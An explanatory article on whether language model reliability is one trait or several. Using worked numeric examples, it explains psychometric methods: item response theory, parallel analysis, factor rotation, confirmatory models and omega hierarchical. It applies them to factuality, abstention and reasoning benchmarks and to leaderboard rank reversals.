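# Is the reliability of language models one trait or several? What factor studies and leaderboard rank reversals show

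## What it would mean for reliability to be a single trait

Large language models are AI systems that write text in response to a prompt. Developers, buyers and regulators compare them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses, and they often summarize the results by calling one model more reliable than another. This treats reliability as a single quantity, like height, which it may not be. Psychologists faced the same question about human intelligence, and researchers now apply the statistical methods that came out of that work, known as psychometrics, to language models.

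*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, shows the difficulty. Language models answer short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They have no search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so admitting ignorance neither raises nor lowers it.

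Around the start of November 2026, two models tied at 46 points on the current version of this test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly, the highest accuracy of any model on Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Subtracting each model's score from its accuracy gives about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions for Fable and about 2 for Argon.

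Suppose a buyer asks which of the two models is more reliable. If a false answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the models tie. If it does twice as much harm, Argon wins by 44 to 24, and if it does half as much, Fable wins by 57 to 47. The question has no answer until the buyer decides how heavily to count false answers against right ones. This could be peculiar to these two models, or it could be normal. To find out, one has to check across many models whether stating facts correctly, declining to answer when ignorant and reasoning well are correlated.

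### Factuality, abstention, reasoning and refusal

Factuality is how often a model's statements of fact are true. One AA-Omniscience item asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The reference answer is 24.8. A second language model grades the replies. It marks 28.0 as incorrect, 25 as partially correct, and a reply that the value is uncertain without a reference table as not attempted. Accuracy on such a test differs from factuality because it divides the right answers by all the questions, including those the model declined. In the example above, leaving partial answers aside, about 76% of Fable's answers and about 96% of Argon's were true.

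Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or the question has none. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much Prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The dose can't be calculated without the dog's weight. A model passes by pointing this out or by asking for the weight, and fails by naming a dose. A model can also abstain while suggesting answers. Under the grading rules of Jackson and colleagues, a model that says it doesn't know who invented a thought experiment, and then offers two possible names, has abstained, even though one of the names is right.

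A good abstention score is also easy to fake. A program that declined every question would pass every abstention item, so Kirichenko and colleagues include answerable questions to check for needless abstention. Jackson and colleagues calculated that such a program would have come fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

Reasoning means working out an answer through a chain of inferences when recall alone is not enough. Test items often come from competition mathematics. The 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which Artificial Analysis lists among its benchmarks, has 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A much easier item in the same format would be "How many three-digit numbers are divisible by 7 but not by 5?" A model gets the answer, 102, by counting the three-digit multiples of 7 (128) and subtracting the multiples of 35 (26).

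These categories describe what a model has to do, and the subject matter can be the same in all of them. Kirichenko and colleagues turned mathematics and science problems into abstention items by deleting the context before the final question. A model that had learned to always give a number would do well on the original problem and badly on the version without the context.

Refusing a harmful request differs from abstaining out of uncertainty, though the wording of the reply may be identical. A model that will not explain how to make a nerve agent may know exactly how to do it. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, counts refusal because of potential harm as one form of abstention, while Kirichenko and colleagues keep the two separate. The single-trait question requires that separation, since a model could be strict about dangerous chemistry and still invent court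 cases. *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that the correct response on safety benchmarks is often a refusal, whereas a refusal earns no credit on a factual question with a known answer.

### Other things people mean by reliability

A reliable model is one that people can depend on, and engineers have tried to make that definition precise. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing to assess AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools. It distinguishes consistency between runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm a failure does. It defines all four independently of accuracy because a capable system can still fail erratically. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026)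 adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. These schemes are useful for deciding what to measure, but they do not settle how many traits there are, because scores on all six properties could still rise and fall together.

Measurement reliability is a property of scores, the share of their variance that is not measurement error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is inaccurate but reliable in this sense because it is consistent. Similarly, a model that makes up the answer to every second question in every run is a poor source of facts, but a good benchmark can still measure how poor it is with very little error.

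Reliability can also mean consistency under rephrasing. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded versions of the same factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy typically changed by 5 percentage points or less, but for some models up to 23% of the questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out in the average. Consistency doesn't guarantee factuality, since a model can give the same false date for every wording.

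### The response matrix and the latent trait

To ask whether several behaviours share one trait, researchers start from a response matrix. It is a table with one row per model and one column per item, an item being a single question or prompt, and each cell holds the model's score on that item, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Real ones are large. The Stanford AIMS Lab collection has a matrix of 48 models by 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and one of 134 systems by 500 items for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. An invented matrix of four models and five items is enough to show the idea:

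| Model | Factual item, easy | Factual item, hard | Reasoning item | Abstention item, easy | Abstention item, hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A latent trait is an unobserved quantity, inferred from a pattern of answers like this one, that is supposed to explain why some models pass more items than others. Y and Z fit a one-trait explanation well. Y passes every item that Z passes and three more, so it can be said to have more of the trait. W and X are harder to explain this way. Both pass three items, but W passes the factual and reasoning items and fails both abstention items, while X does nearly the reverse, so the total describes neither model.

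### The two-parameter logistic model

Item response theory (IRT) turns this intuition into equations. It is a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's latent trait together with the properties of each item, and *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field, lists scoring people's test performance and linking different tests among its uses. For language models, researchers often use the two-parameter logistic version, as Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) do in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*:

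P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

- θ (theta) is the model's position on the latent trait, one number per model.
- b is the item's difficulty, the value of θ at which a model has an even chance of passing.
- a is the item's discrimination: how sharply the item separates models that are high on the trait from models that are low on it.
- σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

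A model with θ = 1 has about a 73% chance of passing an item with a = 2 and b = 0.5, because a(θ − b) = 2 × 0.5 = 1 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73. A weaker model with θ = 0 has a chance of σ(−1), or about 27%. If the discrimination a were 0.5 and the difficulty b stayed the same, the chances would be about 56% and 44%, and the item would barely separate the two models.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the θ scale has no natural origin or unit, so analysts have to fix both by convention. A common choice, used in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), is a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a model with θ = 1 is one standard deviation above the average. Because nobody observes θ, a or b directly, software estimates them from the matrix of ones and zeros by searching for values that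 would have made that matrix probable.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the same equation to eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response rather than a correct answer as a pass. Discrimination varied about tenfold among the items within each benchmark, and the simpler Rasch model, in which all items discriminate equally, did not fit the data. Low discrimination can also indicate a bad item. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of their weakly discriminating items had the wrong answer key.

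### What a one-trait view predicts

On the one-trait view, each model has a single θ, and once it is known, the kind of item doesn't help predict the model's response beyond the item's discrimination a and difficulty b. Psychometricians call the underlying assumption local independence.

If reliability is a single trait, two items can be correlated across all models but not among models with the same θ. Suppose half of all models have θ = 1 and half have θ = 0, and that a factual item and an abstention item both have a = 2 and b = 0.5. A model picked at random has a 50% chance of passing the abstention item. If it has passed the factual item, the chance rises to 61%, because it is now more likely to be one of the strong models. The single trait fully explains this correlation. If the model is already known to have θ = 1, its chance of passing the abstention item is 73% whether or not it passed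 the factual item. If researchers find an association that remains after accounting for θ, the items share something else, and formal tests for the number of traits look for this kind of remaining association. The cause may be mundane, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* warns, because two questions about the same reading passage will also have a remaining association.

If reliability is a single trait, the models that do better on factual items must also be the ones that do better on abstention items. A model's scores on the two sets need not be equal. Abstention items may be far harder, so that models average 90% on the factual items and 30% on the abstention items, and a single trait can still account for the data.

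Researchers can also use a one-trait equation without believing that there is only one trait. Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate θ for each of six benchmarks after finding that a single θ for all six gave worse results. Equations with several traits also gave worse results, so their choice is little evidence of how many traits there are.

### Rank reversals

A rank reversal occurs when one model beats another on one score but loses to it on a second. For example, Fable 5.1 answered 68 questions per hundred correctly, against 48 for Argon, but Argon avoided giving a false answer on about 98 per hundred, against 78 for Fable 5.1. Newer models also show rank reversals. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A model's hallucination rate is the share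 of questions it didn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Astra's rate was 59%, against 4% for Argon.

This looks like evidence against a single trait because, in the equation, the chance of passing rises with θ on every item as long as a is positive. The model with the higher θ therefore has the better chance on every item of every kind, and the higher expected score on any benchmark made of such items. Difficulty cannot change the order. If an abstention item has a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 1, the models with θ = 1 and θ = 0 will pass it 12% and 5% of the time, so both do badly but rank the same as before. Stanford AIMS Lab calls the general condition single cancellation. If one model has the better chance on some item, it must have the better chance on all of them. A model that beats another at mathematics but trails it at coding violates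 this condition.

An equation that allows rank reversals needs a term besides θ. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places models and items on the same two-dimensional map and treats an item as easier for the models closer to it, so two models with the same θ can have different strengths.

However, the argument from the equation applies to expected scores, and published scores contain errors that can reverse the order of two models even if reliability is a single trait. In the invented matrix, W beats X on the factual items by one answer, which could be a lucky guess. It is much harder to explain by luck a gap of twenty points in each direction on a test that started with 6,000 questions.

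## How psychometrics tests for one trait or several

Factor analysis, the usual way of counting traits, compares all the models at once to find which scores rise and fall together. A rank reversal involves only two models, which can differ for many reasons.

Suppose 100 language models each take six tests, two of reasoning (R1 and R2), two of factuality (F1 and F2) and two of abstention (A1 and A2). These are invented correlations between their scores:

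| | R1 | R2 | F1 | F2 | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| R2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| F1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| F2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |

Abstention is clearly a separate trait. It is harder to tell whether reasoning and factuality are one trait or two, and with hundreds of items nobody could tell how many traits there are just by looking.

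Analysts can also correlate single items instead of whole tests, but when items are scored pass or fail, differences in difficulty can distort the correlations. Suppose 90% of models pass an easy item, 10% pass a hard one, and every model that passes the hard item also passes the easy one. A single trait explains this pattern perfectly, yet the ordinary correlation between the two items is only 0.11. Items of similar difficulty can correlate much more highly, so an analyst may wrongly infer one trait for easy items and another for hard ones. The usual remedy is the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that a model passes an item when an underlying, normally distributed quantity crosses a threshold, and it estimates the correlation between the quantities for the two items. Hardy (2026), in *Refactor Analysis*, treats the choice of correlation as a hypothesis that analysts should test against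 the data.

### Eigenvalues and parallel analysis

Psychometricians first rescale each of the six tests to a variance of 1, so the total variance is 6. They then combine the tests into a weighted sum, choosing weights whose squares add up to 1 and that give the sum the largest possible variance. That variance is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance that another such sum can have while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on up to the sixth.

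The eigenvalues here are 2.77, 1.63, 0.70, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30. Each corresponds to a weighted sum of test scores. The first sum is close to an average of the reasoning and factuality tests, the second is close to an average of the abstention tests, and the third is the difference between reasoning and factuality.

If the six tests were uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 in an infinitely large sample. In a sample of 100 models, chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 and others below. An old rule counts every eigenvalue above 1 as a factor, so using it would produce factors even when the tests share no trait.

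In 1965 the psychologist John Horn proposed a better comparison, called parallel analysis. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real data, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the average random eigenvalue in the same position. For 100 models and six tests, the first three random eigenvalues average roughly 1.35, 1.2 and 1.05. The first two real eigenvalues, 2.77 and 1.63, are above these averages and the third, 0.70, is below, so the analyst keeps two factors. Braeken and van Assen, in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, describe parallel analysis as the current gold standard among the popular methods, all of which rely on eigenvalues.

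Even so, parallel analysis can miss a real trait. The six eigenvalues add up to 6, and the two large ones account for 4.40, which leaves 1.60 for the other four. The later eigenvalues are much larger in random data, so a weak third trait can easily fall short of the threshold. In this example, parallel analysis doesn't detect that the reasoning tests correlate more with each other (0.7) than with the factuality tests (0.5).

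### Exploratory factor analysis and rotation

The analyst now has to work out what the two factors are. Exploratory factor analysis treats each test score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus a residual that belongs to that test alone. The analyst fixes only the number of factors and estimates the weights, called loadings, from the data to see which tests load on which factors. *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a psychometrics textbook chapter, distinguishes factors, which are meant to explain the correlations, from components, which describe them. The weighted sums behind the eigenvalues are components.

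A least-squares fit of two factors to the invented correlations gives the loadings in the "unrotated" columns below. The loadings in the "rotated" columns fit exactly as well.

| Tests | Factor 1, unrotated | Factor 2, unrotated | Factor 1, rotated | Factor 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2, F1, F2 | 0.73 | −0.16 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A1, A2 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.84 |

The unrotated and rotated loadings both imply a correlation of about 0.10 between a reasoning test and an abstention test. The unrotated loadings give 0.73 × 0.31 + (−0.16) × 0.78 ≈ 0.10. The rotated factors correlate at 0.16, so the rotated loadings give 0.75 × 0.84 × 0.16 ≈ 0.10.

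Rotation changes the tests' loadings on the factors but not how well the factors fit the data, so the data can't show which rotation is right. Analysts usually choose the one that makes each test load heavily on one factor and very little on the others, because it is easier to interpret. The choice can change a reader's impression of the results. The unrotated columns look like a general factor plus a second factor on which abstention and the other tests have opposite signs, even though abstention correlates positively with every other test.

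Some rotations force the factors to be uncorrelated, while oblique rotations, like the one in the table, let them correlate. An oblique rotation seems the more sensible default for language models, because training a bigger model on more data may improve several separate traits at once.

The analyst also chooses the names and signs of factors. Multiplying all the loadings on the abstention factor by −1 and flipping the sign of its correlation with the other factor doesn't change the fit, but a high score now belongs to a model that guesses. One analyst could name the factor "caution" and another "overconfidence" from the same data. Naming a strong first factor is riskier. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in language model benchmarks appears to be a proxy for model size, in which case "general ability" may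 be the wrong name for it.

### The structures that confirmatory analysis compares

In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst specifies in advance which loadings are zero and which factors may correlate, estimates the remaining parameters, and checks how closely the result reproduces the observed correlations. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tests six rival structures this way on language model benchmarks. Five of them cover the main answers to whether there is one trait or several.

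The simplest has one factor:

y_ij = λ_j g_i + ε_ij

Here y_ij is the score of model i on test j, measured from the average, g_i is the model's position on the single trait, λ_j is the test's loading and ε_ij is the residual. With standardized scores, the correlation between two tests must equal the product of their loadings. The R1–R2 correlation times the A1–A2 correlation should therefore equal the R1–A1 correlation times the R2–A2 correlation, because both are the product of the same four loadings. In the example, the results are 0.49 and 0.01, so no choice of loadings can reproduce these correlations. The best single factor loads at about 0.75 on the reasoning and factuality tests and about 0.16 on the abstention tests, which implies a correlation of about 0.03 between the two abstention tests. The actual correlation is 0.70.

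An independent-factors structure has separate, uncorrelated factors for reasoning, factuality and abstention. It reproduces the correlations between paired tests of the same trait, but it implies a correlation of zero between reasoning and factuality tests, whereas the correlation in the data is 0.5.

A model that allows the three factors to correlate fits the data exactly. Every test loads on its own factor at 0.84, the reasoning and factuality factors correlate at 0.71, and the abstention factor correlates with each of them at 0.14. The correlation of 0.71 is higher than the 0.5 between the reasoning and factuality tests because the factors exclude each test's residual, which includes measurement error.

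A hierarchical model explains those correlations with a general factor, g, one level above the traits. Each trait k depends on g through f_k = γ_k g + δ_k, where γ_k is how strongly the trait depends on g and δ_k is the part of the trait that g doesn't explain. The tests depend on g only through the three traits.

In a bifactor structure, each test depends directly on a general factor and also on one specific factor that it shares with its own group:

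y_ij = λ_j^(g) g_i + λ_j^(s) s_ik + ε_ij

The specific factor s_ik is model i's position on whatever the tests in group k share beyond g. The specific factors are uncorrelated with g and with each other. In the example, the reasoning and factuality tests load 0.71 on g and 0.45 on their own specific factors, and the abstention tests load 0.14 on g and 0.82 on theirs. The two reasoning tests then correlate at 0.71² + 0.45² ≈ 0.70, as the example requires.

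So correlated factors, a hierarchy and a bifactor structure all reproduce the table perfectly, and more data of this kind would not distinguish them. With three traits, a hierarchy has three links to match three correlations, so it can usually match them whatever their values. With four traits, it has only four links to match six correlations, so it can fail, which makes it testable.

Items may correlate without a common cause. In the 2026 edition of *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo point out that network models, which link items directly without a latent trait, can look very similar in the data to latent-trait models. For instance, better reasoning might help a language model notice that a question lacks a crucial number, and so raise its abstention score without a deeper trait causing both.

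### Multidimensional item response theory

For items that a model simply passes or fails, IRT does the same job as these factor equations. *Item Response Theory* describes IRT models as latent factor models for categorical responses. To allow several traits, one adds a term for each to the two-parameter logistic equation. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, an earlier edition of the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook, give the equation for any number of traits. With two it is:

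P(pass) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

Let θ₁ be factuality and θ₂ be reasoning. The item has a discrimination for each, a₁ and a₂, and a higher d makes it easier. Suppose an item has a₁ = 1, a₂ = 2 and d = −2. Model K is stronger on factuality (θ₁ = 2, θ₂ = 0.5) and model L is stronger on reasoning (θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 1.5). The sum inside the brackets is 1 for both, so both have a 73% chance of passing. On this item, one more unit of reasoning makes up for two fewer units of factuality.

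Other items separate K from L. If the item depended only on factuality (a₂ = 0), K's chance would be 50% and L's would be 12%. If it depended only on reasoning (a₁ = 0), K's would be 27% and L's would be 73%. A model with a single θ and positive discriminations cannot produce this rank reversal.

Discriminations can also be negative. If a benchmark counts only right answers, a model that readily abstains misses the points it would have got from lucky guesses, so hard items on that benchmark could have a negative discrimination on an abstention trait.

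Because the equation adds the traits, enough of one can always make up for a lack of another. A model with θ₁ = −3 and θ₂ = 3 also has a 73% chance of passing the original item. Such compensation is plausible if a model can work out an answer it doesn't remember, but not if the question asks how many years separated two obscure events, since subtraction doesn't help without the dates. Noncompensatory versions of IRT handle such items by multiplying the chances of success at each step. A model with a 5% chance of recalling the dates and a 95% chance of subtracting correctly would have just under a 5% chance of passing.

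The bifactor structure carries over as well. Hardy and colleagues fit a version in which each item has one discrimination for the general trait and one for a trait specific to its benchmark.

### How analysts choose between structures

Most measures of fit start from a χ² statistic, which grows with the mismatch between the observed correlations and those a structure implies, and with N, the number of language models. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of observed variances and covariances (21 for six tests) minus the number of parameters the analyst estimates. A correct structure should have a χ² of about df.

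RMSEA = √[ max(χ² − df, 0) / (df × (N − 1)) ]

CFI = 1 − max(χ² − df, 0) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the factor model's misfit with that of a baseline model, marked 0 in the formula, in which no two tests correlate. The best possible CFI is 1. By common rules of thumb, a factor model fits well if its RMSEA is at most about 0.06 and its CFI is at least about 0.95.

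The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria penalize complexity more directly. L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted structure and k is the number of estimated parameters:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln N

Lower values of AIC and BIC are better, and only differences between structures matter. With 100 language models, each additional parameter raises the penalty by 2 points in AIC and 4.6 in BIC, so BIC favors simpler structures.

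The next table applies all four to the invented data. To keep the comparison simple, the two tests in each pair have equal loadings.

| Structure | k | χ² | RMSEA | CFI | AIC above lowest | BIC above lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 9 | 90 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 84 | 77 |
| Three independent factors | 9 | 44 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 38 | 30 |
| Two correlated factors, with reasoning and factuality merged | 10 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 21 | 16 |
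| Three correlated factors, hierarchy or bifactor | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three-trait model does best on every criterion, although parallel analysis found only two traits. In the confirmatory analysis, the analyst specified which tests belong together, which makes a modest difference between reasoning and factuality much easier to detect. The χ² is exactly zero only because the example is tidy, and real samples never fit perfectly.

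However, a flexible structure can fit well by matching chance patterns in the data. To check for this, Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the items between benchmarks and refitted the structures, and the flexible ones could still fit well. They also tested how well each structure predicted held-out responses, using AUC, the probability that a correct response receives a higher predicted chance of being correct than an incorrect one does. A bifactor structure whose specific factors could correlate had the best RMSEA, at 0.04, but an AUC of only 0.77. The ordinary bifactor structure had an RMSEA of 0.05 and an AUC of 0.95.

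Hardy objects more broadly that fit indices only compare one set of correlations with another. He instead uses the one-factor solution to rebuild the original response matrix, estimating one number per row and one per column and multiplying them to fill each cell. In a stricter version, the analyst hides whole blocks of rows and columns and tests how well the factor predicts unseen test-takers' responses to unseen items. Across 200 public datasets of pass-or-fail responses, the conventional indices agreed closely with each other but were only weakly related to how well the factor recovered the responses. So an excellent RMSEA for a one-factor structure is not enough to show that one number summarizes the data well.

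A single-trait model can predict poorly because of how its parameters were estimated, so poor prediction isn't conclusive evidence of several traits either. *Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) kept one ability per language model and the same IRT equation, and raised the AUC from around 0.7 to 0.85 just by estimating the parameters with neural networks.

The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends checking whether an extra term changes the main conclusion, such as the ranking of models. With thousands of items, there can be clear statistical evidence of a second trait even if including it changes no model's rank.

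### Omega hierarchical

Once analysts have a bifactor structure, they can ask how much of the total score comes from the general factor. Omega hierarchical is the answer, as a share of the variance in total scores:

ω_h = (Σ λ_j^(g))² / Var(total)

In the invented data, the general loadings add up to 4 × 0.71 + 2 × 0.14 ≈ 3.11, and 3.11² is about 9.7. The variance of the total is the sum of all 36 entries in the correlation table, 15.8. Dividing 9.7 by 15.8 gives an ω_h of about 0.61. The specific factors account for another 27% of the variance, and the residuals for 11%.

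For a rough overall ranking, 61% may be tolerable, but it isn't evidence about abstention. When only the two abstention tests are summed, the general factor explains 2% of the variance and the abstention-specific factor explains 80%. The general factor in this example is a reasoning-and-factuality factor, and the total looks general mainly because four of the six tests measure reasoning or factuality.

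Omega hierarchical also helps avoid a common misreading of Cronbach's alpha, the best-known coefficient of measurement reliability. Alpha rises as items correlate more and as the test gets longer. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a high alpha does not show that a test measures one thing. Suppose a test has 50 items that measure factuality and 50 that measure abstention, where items of the same kind correlate at 0.3 and items of different kinds do not correlate at all. Alpha is then about 0.95, which most people would consider superb, even though the two halves are unrelated. Omega hierarchical is zero because there is no general factor.

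### When both answers are right

The answers "one trait" and "several traits" are often compatible. *Analysis of Dimensionality*, an IRT textbook chapter, mentions patient questionnaires, whose items come from several correlated subdomains. The same could easily be true of language model benchmarks.

If the abstention tests in the invented data correlated with the reasoning and factuality tests at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the eigenvalues would be 3.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30, and parallel analysis would find a single factor. Omega hierarchical would rise to 0.81. An analyst who stopped there would report that reliability is one trait.

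Yet the same data fit three traits that correlate at 0.71. That is strong by most standards, but it leaves about half of the variance in abstention unexplained by reasoning. If the traits are normally distributed, two models picked at random will rank in opposite orders on reasoning and abstention about a quarter of the time, even without measurement error. A buyer who needs a model that abstains when it lacks the answer would often choose badly by picking the best reasoner.

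Whether to report separate scores then depends on how precisely the tests measure each trait. In the changed example, the two abstention tests alone account for 82% of the variance in the abstention trait, and the total of all six tests accounts for 74%, so the separate score measures abstention slightly better. If the abstention tests were much noisier, the total would measure it better, even though abstention would still be a separate trait.

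## The general factor in capability benchmarks

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He attributed this to a single trait, general intelligence, now usually written *g*. In human test batteries, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. Language models show the same pattern, often more strongly. This pattern is the best evidence for ranking them on a single scale.

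### Three factors or one

The early studies disagreed. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large benchmark collection. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. They settled on three correlated factors, which together explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). Instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, correlated with higher reasoning scores (0.44) and lower language modeling scores (−0.50). This looks like good evidence for several abilities, since a single ability can't rise and fall at the same time.

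The three-factor solution fit the data poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.26 and a CFI of 0.70, far from the usual thresholds of 0.06 and 0.95. Burnell and colleagues attributed this to the small sample, and a Bayesian analysis, which handles small samples better, produced similar factors. But the reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while the next best model scored 1.04. Those two models account for about 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor mostly separates them from the other 27. Comprehension also correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modeling at 0.43, so there could still be a general factor above all three.

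Other researchers found a general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts the three factors with the single factor found in a 2023 analysis by Ilić, and attributes the conflict partly to test batteries that are too narrow. Ilić and Gignac (2024) also reported a general factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, and ask in the subtitle whether it indicates general intelligence or achievement. A student who crams for every exam will do well on all of them without necessarily being quick to learn anything new, and the same could be true of a model trained on much of the internet.

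### Ten benchmarks and one factor

The case for one dimension is much stronger in recent data. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, took the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loaded on it at more than 0.76:

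| Benchmark | What earns credit | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Right answers to graduate-level science questions | 0.943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Working code for programming problems | 0.926 |
| SciCode | Working code for scientific research problems | 0.922 |
| AA-LCR | Right answers that require reasoning over long documents | 0.875 |
| AIME 2025 | Right answers to competition mathematics problems | 0.870 |
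| IFBench | Following precise instructions that a program can check | 0.861 |
| Terminal-Bench | Completing tasks on a computer's command line | 0.834 |
| MMLU-Pro | Right answers to multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 0.825 |
| τ-Bench | Completing customer-service tasks with a simulated user | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Right answers to expert-level questions in many fields | 0.768 |

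None of the ten gives credit for abstaining when the model doesn't know the answer.

Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, which is 89% for GPQA Diamond and 59% for Humanity's Last Exam. The 75% is the average of the ten squared loadings. The case for a single number is even stronger than that average suggests, because the peculiarities of individual benchmarks largely cancel out in a total score. If the ten residuals are unrelated, as a one-factor structure assumes, the factor accounts for about 97% of the variance in the sum of the standardized scores. A buyer who only wants to know which model is better at this sort of work therefore loses almost no information by comparing totals.

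Models that are better at contest mathematics are usually better at customer service too, even though the two tasks have little in common. Something must improve performance on all ten tasks at once, and model size is an obvious candidate.

Haznitrama and colleagues then adapted three neuropsychological tests, of abstract pattern reasoning, spatial working memory and cognitive flexibility, and gave them to ten models. The average score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks, so even tests from a different tradition mostly reproduced the familiar ranking. But when the pattern puzzles were presented as images, scores on them correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Visual reasoning may be a separate ability, but ten models are too few to tell, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

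### The Epoch Capabilities Index and its second component

The research group Epoch AI has built an index on the idea of one dimension. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one general capability number per model. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles the two-parameter logistic equation, with whole benchmarks in place of items:

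score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which serves as its discrimination parameter. The models don't all need to be tested on the same benchmarks. If enough models have scores on both an old benchmark and a new one, Epoch AI can use those scores to estimate how much harder the new one is, and then compare models released years apart.

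The ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and that a highly specialized model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. Small differences in score mean little. In Epoch AI's data for models released up to June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro leads Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, but both have confidence ranges of about 158 to 170.

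The equation assumes one dimension and would produce a ranking even if there were several. The evidence for the assumption is that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of at least 0.68 between pairs of benchmarks, both within the same category and across categories. Correlations between individual benchmarks and the ECI had a median of 0.90 and a minimum of 0.46, though some correlation is expected because each benchmark is an input to the index.

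Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI cautions that models separated by years differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that span a long period correlate more highly. This effect can be large. If two benchmarks are uncorrelated within each of two equally large generations of models, but the later generation averages three standard deviations higher on both, the correlation across all the models is 0.69. Yet a model's score on one benchmark still doesn't help predict how it compares with its contemporaries on the other. A buyer choosing between this month's models cares about the correlation within a generation.

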